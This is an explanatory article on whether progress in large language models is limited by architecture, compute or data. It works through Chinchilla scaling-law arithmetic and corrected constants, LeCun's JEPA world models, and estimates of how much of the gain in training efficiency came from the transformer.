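# Whether AI progress is limited by architecture, computing power or data, and whether reinforcement learning can get around the data limit

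## What architecture, compute and data are, and what it means for one to be the limit

Large language models are the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. They take in text and produce more of it, one piece at a time, which also lets them write software, prove theorems and operate other programs. Making a model requires an architecture, compute and data. The architecture is the design of the network of calculations inside the model, compute is the computing power used to train it, and data is the material it learns from, mostly text that people wrote. Researchers disagree about which of these limits the most capable models, called frontier models, and therefore about what it would take to improve them further. They also disagree about whether reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, frees developers from needing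 more human text.

### How a developer makes a frontier model

A language model is a neural network, a long series of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each layer works on the output of the layer before it, and adjustable numbers called parameters set how strongly each unit affects the next. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary software, in which engineers write the instructions by hand. A model's parameters start as random numbers, and training gradually adjusts them using examples.

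Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the training of one such model from the first stage to the last. The network reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, from a fixed vocabulary of 200,019. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, it receives a stretch of text and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Microsoft did this with 30 trillion tokens of web pages, code, books, papers and news, on about 8,000 specialised chips. A further 3.55 trillion tokens followed, with more emphasis on science, mathematics and programming. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge and can continue almost any text plausibly, but hasn't yet been trained in how to behave towards a user or work through a long task.

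Later training, or post-training, supplies that. Developers may show the base model examples of good answers, and they apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Sometimes the reward reflects what human judges prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for instance by running the code that the model wrote. Microsoft AI ran reinforcement learning for thousands of steps on three specialist versions of its model, then combined them. One specialised in scientific reasoning, one in coding and tool use, and one in helpfulness and safety. Reinforcement learning used to play a smaller part. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace its development from the last of three stages in the single pipeline of 2022 to the main part of the Chinese company DeepSeek's training of its R1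 model in 2025.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on a pair of numbers. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. Microsoft's network has about a trillion parameters, but half of its layers contain 512 alternative blocks, or "experts", and send each token through only eight of them, so only about 35 billion parameters are used for any one token. Multiplying six operations by 35 billion parameters and 33.55 trillion tokens gives roughly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Bengio and colleagues put the largest training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, more than ten times as much.

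A model's architecture is distinct from its size. Before training the full model, Microsoft built a family of smaller ones in which the number of layers determines nearly every other dimension. They share one architecture, though the smallest has 12 layers and 3.9 billion parameters and the largest has 78 layers and about a trillion. Putting experts in every layer would change the architecture, as would changing how much of the earlier text each layer can use. In Microsoft's design, five of every six layers use only the nearest 512 tokens, while the sixth uses the whole text. Even with changes of that kind, the model would still be a transformer, the design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that most leading models still use. The transformer's distinguishing part is attention, which weighs how relevant each earlier token is to the current one.

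Bengio and colleagues name compute, data and algorithmic advances as the drivers of progress. Algorithmic advances include better training procedures as well as new architectures, so evidence that algorithms have improved a great deal is not enough to show that new architectures are responsible.

### Loss and perplexity

To tell whether an input is holding a model back, we need a measure of how good the model is. The usual measure in pretraining is loss, the average error in predicting the next token of text that the developer kept out of the training data. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so it is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls.

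Suppose a model predicts three tokens and gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The errors are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average, the loss, is 1.39. Perplexity undoes the logarithm by raising e to the power of the loss, which gives 4. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures.

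In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its own models, measured on the company's internal code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. Perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.5 to 2.1. These differences look small, but according to OpenAI the first model could hold a fluent conversation and the last began to solve open problems in mathematics. No one knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

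A loss figure depends on the test text and on how the developer splits text into tokens, so figures from different companies are rarely comparable. Microsoft could compare the loss of its MAI-2 Base, 0.819, with that of OpenAI's models only because MAI-2 Base uses the same tokens and Microsoft had permission to use the same test. Loss also cannot fall to zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable in principle, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss. When loss falls more slowly, the model may be short of some input, or it may merely be getting close to that minimum.

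Loss also misses most of what happens after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes that the same chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the shift to models that reason at length before answering. A company's products can therefore improve quickly while its models' loss barely improves, so anyone who says progress has hit a limit should specify which kind of progress.

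### When an input is the limit

An input is the limit when more of it, with everything else unchanged, would make the model noticeably better, while more of the others would not. For architecture, "more" means a better design. Suppose a company has already trained on all the suitable text it can get. If it doubles its chips, it can train a larger network or go over the same text again. If neither would help much but a trillion new tokens would, data is the limit and the training run is data-bound. A run is compute-bound if extra computing power would help most, and model-bound if the network has too few parameters, which is a problem with its size, not its design.

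The test is less clear-cut in practice, because sensible developers match the size of the network and the amount of text to their chips so that no input is wasted. A well-balanced run may therefore have no single limit, and only increasing two inputs together will help much. The next section gives the formula that quantifies these trade-offs.

Deciding what counts as "noticeably" also involves a judgment about money. In *Scaling AI*, an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2023) used OpenAI's published results on a set of programming problems to estimate the effect of larger training budgets. He estimated that going from $10 million to $100 million raised the success rate from about 64% to 74%, and that a trillion dollars would bring it to about 91%. The record at the time was already 94.4%, held by a system that adapted the existing GPT-4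 to programming. More compute alone would have helped, but adapting an existing model helped more and cost far less. The figures are old and the extrapolation is long, but whether an input counts as the limit still depends on the price considered.

Microsoft AI found that the apparent benefit of a new design or dataset often shrinks as the compute budget grows, so the company tests each change at several sizes before adopting it. An architecture that seems to remove a bottleneck in a small model may therefore do little for a large one.

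### One run, one year, one decade

Much of the disagreement comes from people thinking about different time spans. Within a single training run, the chips, the text and the design are all fixed, and which of them is the limit still varies from case to case. Lohn assumes in his general forecasts that there is enough data for compute to be the limiting factor, but he points to machine translation as an exception. For many languages, so little translated text exists that a larger model would be wasted, and researchers in that area have focused on getting around the shortage.

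Over a year, a laboratory can license more text, hire people, redesign its network or rent more chips, but its projects compete for all of these. In October 2025, *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, reported estimates by Josh You, an analyst at the research group Epoch AI, of what OpenAI would have needed to keep making each model about a hundred times larger than the last. The company had around 500,000 chips at the start of that year. A pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, occupying about half the stock for three months. But OpenAI also needed chips to run experiments and to answer its users' requests, which took 44% of its compute by one estimate. It had also found ways to get more performance from the same compute. GPT-5 came out that summer with less pretraining compute than its predecessor,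 according to Epoch. You's figures suggest that this was at least partly because OpenAI needed its chips for other work, although many observers took the smaller run as a sign that extra compute no longer brought worthwhile gains.

Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on research and development. A laboratory may therefore have plenty of computing power for its final training run but too little research compute, which it needs for the experiments that determine how to design that run. Other inputs can also be scarce. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists human labour and AI coding agents as inputs to research, alongside data and compute. When the company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its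 staff. Stated preferences are weak evidence, but these show that researchers may see the bottleneck as something other than architecture, compute or data.

Over a decade, the supplies of computing power and data change at very different speeds. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes the pace of recent AI progress to resources that existed before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and vast quantities of text were already in digital form. These reserves were a one-time advantage. The world's AI computing capacity has since grown about a thousandfold.

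Growth now depends on new supply. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. By Bengio and colleagues' figures, the compute used in the largest training runs has historically grown about fivefold a year, and training datasets about 2.5-fold. If chip sales and training compute both kept growing at these rates, the largest runs would take up a growing share of the world's chips, which cannot go on indefinitely. Datasets face a different constraint, since the amount people write does not grow 2.5-fold each year. Architecture can hardly be changed in the middle of a training run, but it can be replaced within ten years, and the transformer itself is younger than that.

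People can therefore name different limits without contradicting each other. An engineer who cannot get chips for an experiment this month is right to call compute the limit, and a forecaster may also be right that text will run short in the 2030s. Neither claim is about whether the transformer architecture can ever match a human being.

### The competing answers

People who see architecture as the limit argue that today's language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, no matter how large they get, and that a different design is necessary. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta to found AMI Labs, is the best-known advocate of this view. In April 2026, he called for systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions in the physical world, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

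People who see compute as the limit think new methods matter little compared with the scale of training. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that he has believed this since 2017. His list of the few things that matter starts with raw compute, followed by the quantity and then the quality of data, so even he does not think compute is enough by itself.

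Those who see data as the limit argue that the kind of progress pretraining has brought will end because the supply of human text grows far more slowly than the supply of chips. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave this view its slogan in December 2024, when he told a machine learning conference that the field had reached "peak data".

The claim for reinforcement learning is that models can keep improving without new human text by attempting tasks whose answers a program can check and training on the results. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton made a broad version of this claim in 2025. They argued that AI systems will eventually learn far more from their own experience than from human data.

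## How scaling laws show which input is holding a model back

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from the size of the network and the amount of text it trains on. Researchers fit the formula to the results of many small training runs and use it to estimate the loss of a larger run. The formula also separates the error caused by having too few parameters from the error caused by having too little text, so developers can work out which input to increase.

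### The formula

The most widely used version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, each of which the model sees once. The other five symbols are constants. Researchers choose their values so that the formula's predictions match the measured losses as closely as possible.

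E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text. A/N^α is the size term, the extra loss from using a finite network, which would remain even with perfect training. B/D^β is the data term, the extra loss from learning from a limited sample of text in a limited number of steps. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the two terms shrink as N and D grow. If α is 0.35, each tenfold increase in parameters reduces the size term to 45% of its previous value. A and B set the overall scale of the two terms.

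Compute has no term of its own because N and D determine it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derived a rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token, or about 6ND in total. This leaves out the operations that attention uses to compare each token with earlier ones, which increase with the length of the text. The omitted operations are usually few by comparison. In a network that passes 8,192 numbers per token from layer to layer, they would equal the counted operations only for texts of about 98,000 tokens.

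With a fixed compute budget, then, a developer who doubles the size of the network has to halve the amount of text.

### How to divide the compute

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as model size, data or compute grows, as long as the other two aren't limiting the model. They concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into model size. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should use about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the data. Developers went on to build larger and larger models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, but all three were trained on between 270 and 300 billion tokens.

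Hoffmann and colleagues instead found that the best model size and the best amount of text grew at about the same rate, so with ten times the compute, both should be roughly 3.2 times as large. That works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. They attributed the discrepancy partly to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters and which developers normally lower over the course of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, so the losses they measured partway through were higher than those of a run planned to end at that point. This distorted their comparison between training on less text and training on more. Many of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained were also very small.

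To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same amount of training compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

The advice was sound, but the constants published with it were wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways, and the one that used the formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the other two. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 240 runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. The original fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing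 them. The original paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13%. The corrected fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods.

This ratio has held up well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in the original paper were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but the best ratio stayed near 20 whichever counts they used. It is much less certain for today's largest runs. Besiroglu and colleagues could only narrow it to between 4 and 40 at 10²⁶ FLOP and above. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that the rule minimises only the training loss for a given training budget. A developer who expects many users may prefer a smaller network trained on more text, because it costs less to run.

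### A worked example

The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For Chinchilla, N is 70 billion and N^0.3478 is about 5,915, so the size term is 482.01 / 5,915, or 0.0815. D is 1.4 trillion and D^0.3658 is about 27,740, so the data term is 2085.43 / 27,740, or 0.0752. Adding these terms to the floor, E, gives a predicted loss of 1.9739. The run takes 6ND, or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

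With ten times the parameters and the same text, the size term falls to 0.0366 and the loss to 1.9290. With ten times the text and the same number of parameters, the data term falls to 0.0324 and the loss to 1.9311. The larger network lowers the loss slightly more, by 0.045 against 0.043, but the constants are too uncertain for a difference that small to matter. Both options use ten times the compute. Using the same compute for 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text lowers the loss more than either, by 0.053.

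Gopher was much less balanced. Its size term is 0.050 and its data term 0.132, so ten times the parameters would have lowered its loss by 0.028, and ten times the text by 0.075. The formula also predicts a higher loss for Gopher than for Chinchilla, about 2.00 against 1.97.

Compute is best split between parameters and tokens when a 1% increase in either lowers the loss by the same amount. This happens when α times the size term equals β times the data term. For Chinchilla, both products are 0.028. For Gopher, they are 0.018 for size and 0.048 for data, so adding 1% more tokens would lower its loss more than adding 1% more parameters.

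The formula also makes the three kinds of limit more precise. Even with unlimited text, a network of Chinchilla's size could not reach a loss below E plus its size term, or 1.899. A run close to that value is model-bound, and only more parameters will help it much. No network trained on 1.4 trillion fresh tokens, however large, could reach a loss below E plus the data term, or 1.892. A run close to that value is data-bound. A run is compute-bound if the developer could still enlarge the network and find more text but lacks the computing power to use them. Chinchilla was compute-bound. Gopher was held back mainly by data, though more text was available. Its developers could have used the same compute to train a smaller network on more text, but that option disappears once text runs out.

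*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) uses the same three terms but allows for reused text. It therefore counts a run with a fixed stock of text as compute-bound as long as repeating or rewriting that text would still lower the loss.

### Where architecture enters

The formula has no term for architecture. One justification is that a transformer's proportions hardly affect its loss. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 while keeping the number of parameters fixed, and the loss changed by only a few per cent. All of those networks were transformers, however. A different architecture can have different constants in the formula, and its value depends on which constants change.

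If the developer always splits compute between model size and training data in the best way, the formula reduces to L = E + K/C^γ, where C is the compute, K is a constant that depends on A and B, and γ combines the two exponents. With the corrected constants, γ is about 0.18.

A design that lowers K by 10% saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. The old design needs about 1.8 times as much compute to match it, whether the budget is 10²⁰ or 10²⁶ FLOP. A second design instead makes γ 10% larger and performs the same as the old one at 10²⁰ FLOP. To match this design, the old one needs 1.6 times as much compute at 10²² FLOP, 2.5 times as much at 10²⁴ and 4 times as much at 10²⁶. A small experiment at 10²⁰ FLOP would show no benefit from the second design, although at today's largest scales its compute advantage is about twice that of the first.

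Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore treat the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed for the same performance, as something that can vary with scale. They found a steeper exponent for transformers than for the LSTM, an older design. But a saving that grows with scale doesn't have to come from a new architecture. By their calculation, switching from Kaplan's division of compute to Hoffmann's was worth a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and more at larger budgets, even though the network's design stayed the same. (They used Hoffmann's faulty constants, so the exact figure is doubtful.)

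Researchers disagree about whether changes to the transformer can still improve the exponent. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues that the exponents are set by general features of these networks, such as the way their many layers average out one another's errors. If so, design details affect only the constants that multiply each term, and savings that grow with scale would require a different class of model. But *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports steeper exponents from transformers that grow deeper during training.

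Architecture can also make up for missing data. Under the corrected constants, a design that halved B would lower the loss by as much as multiplying the text by 6.7, while one that lowered only A would barely help a run limited by data. Better architecture can therefore overcome the shortage of text only by improving B or β, and evidence that a new design saves compute overall doesn't show that it improves either one.

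### What the formula leaves uncertain

The diagnosis depends on the constants, which vary with the training text, how the developer splits it into tokens, and the training recipe. The table below applies three published sets of constants to a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The original constants are Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded values, and the corrected ones are from Besiroglu and colleagues. Qin and colleagues fitted the third set to models trained on Dolma-3, an open collection of text.

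| Constants | Size term | Data term | Fall in loss from 10× parameters | Fall in loss from 10× text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.085 | 0.142 | 0.046 | 0.068 |
| Corrected | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.045 | 0.043 |
| Dolma-3 | 0.175 | 0.086 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

The original constants suggest that the model is limited mostly by text, the corrected constants that text and parameters are balanced, and the Dolma-3 constants that it is limited mostly by parameters. The first two sets come from largely the same training runs, so an error in the fitting was enough to change the result. The Dolma-3 constants come from models with at most 600 million parameters, so applying them to a model more than a hundred times larger is risky. To find out what limits a particular run, a developer needs constants fitted to its own data and model design, preferably from models close in size to the one it plans to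 train.

Even the parameter count, N, can be ambiguous. Hoffmann's formula describes networks that use every parameter for every token. Microsoft AI's recent model has about a trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion of them for each token, so it trained on about 34 tokens per parameter counting all parameters, or about 960 counting only those used for each token.

The floor, E, is uncertain too. It is 1.69 in the original fit and 1.82 in the corrected one. Under the corrected constants, Chinchilla's size and data terms add up to 0.157, and the difference of 0.12 between the two floors is most of that, so the formula gives only a rough idea of how much improvement is left. On Dolma-3, Qin and colleagues estimate E at 1.35, with an interval from 1.0 to 1.6. The different text explains part of the gap between this estimate and the Chinchilla ones, but it doesn't explain the width of the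 interval.

These uncertainties grow when researchers extrapolate. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for other constants that matched the measurements at least as well as the standard fit. At 300 times the largest run in each set, the resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Some of this spread arises because the standard procedure often misses the best fit, and a more thorough search generally narrowed the range. Better searching would not remove the problem entirely, since on artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75.

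The formula may also have the wrong form. Because it adds separate terms for size and data, it implies that extra text lowers the loss equally in small and large networks. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that larger networks gain more from extra text. The formula's errors were greatest where size and data were badly out of balance, which is where a developer would want to use it to tell whether data or model size is limiting a run. The researchers linked the two terms by raising their sum to a fitted power. This cut the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% for the largest of their own models, which they had kept out of the fit. An error of 5% on a loss near 2 is larger than Chinchilla's entire data term. On an older set of runs, the error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. *ArchSpace* (2026) also found that linking the terms gave a closer fit for two newer model families,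 Qwen3.5 and OLMo3.

Finally, the formula predicts loss, which is only loosely related to any particular ability. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large, varied collection of text, but did worse in four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Average scores are more predictable. Qin and colleagues found that their small models' average scores on standard benchmarks closely followed their loss, whether the models had trained on fresh, repeated or rewritten text. The format of a test also affects how predictable its scores are. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study of more than 500 models, found that scores on one format of MMLU varied erratically with model size, so the researchers instead measured the probability that each model gave to the text of the possible answers.

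## How much progress has come from new architectures

The scaling formula describes how one family of networks improves as the networks get larger and are trained on more text. Researchers who think architecture is the limit doubt that this family can reach human-level intelligence at any size, so extrapolating the formula won't settle their objection. The record of earlier designs is more useful because it shows roughly how much the field gained by adopting the transformer and how much later changes added, although most of the measurements come from very small models.

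### The case for a different design

Yann LeCun built the convolutional neural network, an influential design for recognising images, in the late 1980s. In July 2026 he told a conference in Paris that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

As part of his argument, he compares a model with a child. A typical large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes at three bytes per token. Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about two megabytes of visual information a second, or roughly 100 terabytes in all. Bytes are a crude measure here, since one moment of vision looks much like the next. The comparison is also stronger evidence about data than about architecture,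 because a transformer can train on video too.

A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but no model can list every possible next frame of a video. Much of each frame is also unpredictable, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, therefore wants models with a different design. These "world models", as it calls them, would ignore such details and predict an abstract description of what comes next.

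LeCun's design for this is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder network turns a camera image into a short list of numbers. A predictor network takes that list and a proposed action, and estimates the list the encoder would produce for a later image. Training reduces the difference between this estimate and the list the encoder actually produces. Prediction would be trivial if the encoder gave every image the same numbers, so developers add a penalty that keeps the numbers varied across images. To plan, the system runs many action sequences through the predictor and picks the one whose predicted list is closest to the encoder's list for a picture of the goal.

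There is some evidence for the principle. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, cites a study in which a video model's internal numbers became useful for choosing actions because it was trained to predict rather than to reconstruct images. The systems are still tiny. In *LeWAM* (2026), Fu, Siebert and colleagues trained a JEPA with about 17 million parameters, while Microsoft's recent model has about 60,000 times as many. Trained on recordings from ten simulated navigation and handling tasks, the JEPA reached the goal in 93.5% of attempts, against 50.9% for LeWorldModel, an earlier JEPA that LeCun helped to develop. With more distant goals on four of the tasks, its success rate fell to 46.2%, against 10.9% for LeWorldModel. JEPAs are improving quickly, but these results don't compare them with language models.

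In November 2026, LeCun, Randall Balestriero and Kerda Varaku proved that a world model trained only on what actually happened cannot by itself work out what would have happened under a different action, however large it is and however much data it has. For example, if an unknown current pushes a boat off course, the model cannot determine where the boat would have ended up had it steered differently in the same current. Their remedy combines the observed outcome with the model's predictions for other actions. In four physics simulators, it raised the share of variation that the predictions explained from 38–46% to 86–96%, according to Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026). The limit is real, but it applies to world models too, and the remedy needs no retraining or extra parameters, so it is a new way of using a model rather than a new architecture.

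A month earlier, LeCun and Balestriero had reported that a small model trained on good data represents the world better than a language model 660 times its size, as Cadot (2026) described in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*. This is evidence against using size as the measure of a model's quality, but it is weaker evidence about architecture if the small model also had better data.

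AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. By mid-November it had announced no product, model or benchmark result, and its leaders did not expect to have anything to sell for about five years, according to FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, calls world models and language models "complementary", a much milder position than LeCun's. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* gives a 15% chance that a world model will beat the leading language models on a real benchmark by 2028.

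A world model can still use transformers. Fu and colleagues built their predictor from them, as did World Labs with *Atlas* (2026), a rival world model that generates images, video and 3D scenes. World Labs reports that *Atlas* improves with more training compute. LeCun mainly wants to replace the training objective, which people who cite him as an opponent of the transformer often miss.

Ilya Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling, and that another age of research would begin in 2026, give or take a few years, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Research here includes new training methods as well as new architectures. Sutskever has a stake in this prediction because his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion, far less than the largest laboratories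 spend on chips.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, takes a middle position. He said in December 2025 that developers should push scaling as far as it will go, because it will be at least a key component of human-level AI and could be all that is needed. He also suspected one or two more breakthroughs would be necessary. Unlike LeCun, he expects any new idea to build on today's systems.

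### Counting progress in saved compute

Each of the three positions is a forecast based on a view of what drove past progress. Researchers usually measure a new method's contribution by its compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 5 means that the new method reaches the same loss as the old one with a fifth of the compute. This measure puts new architectures, better training procedures and more compute on the same scale.

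The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's size, amount of training text, date and loss on standard test texts. They then fitted a version of the scaling formula in which every year that passes has the same effect as multiplying the parameters and the text by fixed factors:

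L = A/(N·e^(a·t))^α + B/(D·e^(b·t))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates at which methods improve the use of parameters and of text. The main version leaves out the floor, E, which could not be estimated precisely from the data. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

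Extended over nine years, that pace gives a gain of about 22,000. Later papers often quote this figure for 2012 to 2023, but the calculation starts in 2014, and Ho and colleagues call it naive. The largest gain they observed between any two models in their data was less than half that size. Compute in training runs grew about a millionfold over the same period. Using a method from game theory for dividing credit among several causes, they attributed 60–95% of the improvement to scale. The transformer alone accounted for a factor of 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7, which is about a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of progress.

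These figures come from models that companies and universities chose to build, so they can be biased. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) explains how. The fit assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods in a given year. Suppose the laboratories with the best methods use less text because they can beat their rivals without it. Their models will do well on small datasets, so the fit will underestimate the effect of text and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If the best laboratories also have the largest datasets, the fit will attribute too little to the passage of time. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

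There is a hint that the estimated rate of progress is too high. The rate is calculated by dividing by β, the exponent for text. Controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04, which would overstate the rate ninefold. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the models in their data, and Whitfill calls his own figure a first pass. Dividing the whole estimated rate by nine would also be too large a correction, because it would shrink the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold, and controlled experiments have since found larger gains than that even in tiny networks.

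### What the transformer was worth

Gundlach and colleagues ran those experiments, training old and new designs side by side instead of comparing published results. They began with ablations on a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, changing one component at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
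| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's calculations instead of after | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent, as the rule for adjusting parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of each token's position | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, as the function inside each unit | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of rescaling (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| A newer schedule for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

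Multiplying even these modest gains overstates their combined effect. The gains from the four kinds of change made to the transformer since 2017 (rescaling, position encoding, unit function and schedule) multiply to 3.55, but a network with all of them needed only 1.33 times less compute than one with none. The components work better together, so reverting one of them in an otherwise modern network loses more efficiency than it would have in an old one. Similarly, the separate gains between the LSTM, the leading design before the transformer, and a modern transformer multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

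Adding estimates from other studies for better data, better division of text into tokens and mixture of experts brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

The missing part may come from gains that grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, tuned the learning rate for each family, and fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased. To reach a loss of 5.3, it needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, and to reach 4.4, it needed 29 times less. A transformer without the post-2017 components improved almost as fast with added compute as a modern one, so the steeper curve came from the basic design, not the later refinements.

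They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the training compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the switch from the LSTM to the transformer accounts for a factor of 352. Dividing compute better between parameters and text contributes the factor of 3.7 already mentioned, and everything else, including mixture of experts, contributes 2.6. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total. Ho and colleagues' figure is 6.5 times as large, a gap that better data or many small improvements could explain.

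The estimate for 2023 extrapolates to networks with over 100,000 times as much training compute as the largest LSTM runs, which used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. When the researchers made the difference between the slopes 25% smaller or larger, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. A loss of 5.3 also corresponds to a perplexity of 200, so the experiment doesn't show how an LSTM would perform at the level of fluent text.

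The experiment's setup could have favoured either design. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs. A similar effort might have improved the LSTM's results. Their LSTM had a single layer, which worked better than two at every size they tried, but that may not hold for networks thousands of times larger. On the other hand, they trained on stretches of only 128 tokens. Transformers probably benefit more than LSTMs from longer texts, so the experiment may understate their advantage.

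### Why both sides can claim the result

If the reconstruction is even roughly right, one change of architecture, the transformer, improved training efficiency more than all the other measured changes combined. This supports LeCun and Sutskever. The transformer also dates from 2017, within Sutskever's first age of research, and the age of scaling that followed drew on it.

The same numbers also support the view that compute matters. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods produced only about a 20-fold gain, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade. Most of the 3,360-fold gain appeared because laboratories built much larger models with a design they already had. A developer who adopted the transformer but kept a small compute budget would have seen only a fraction of the benefit.

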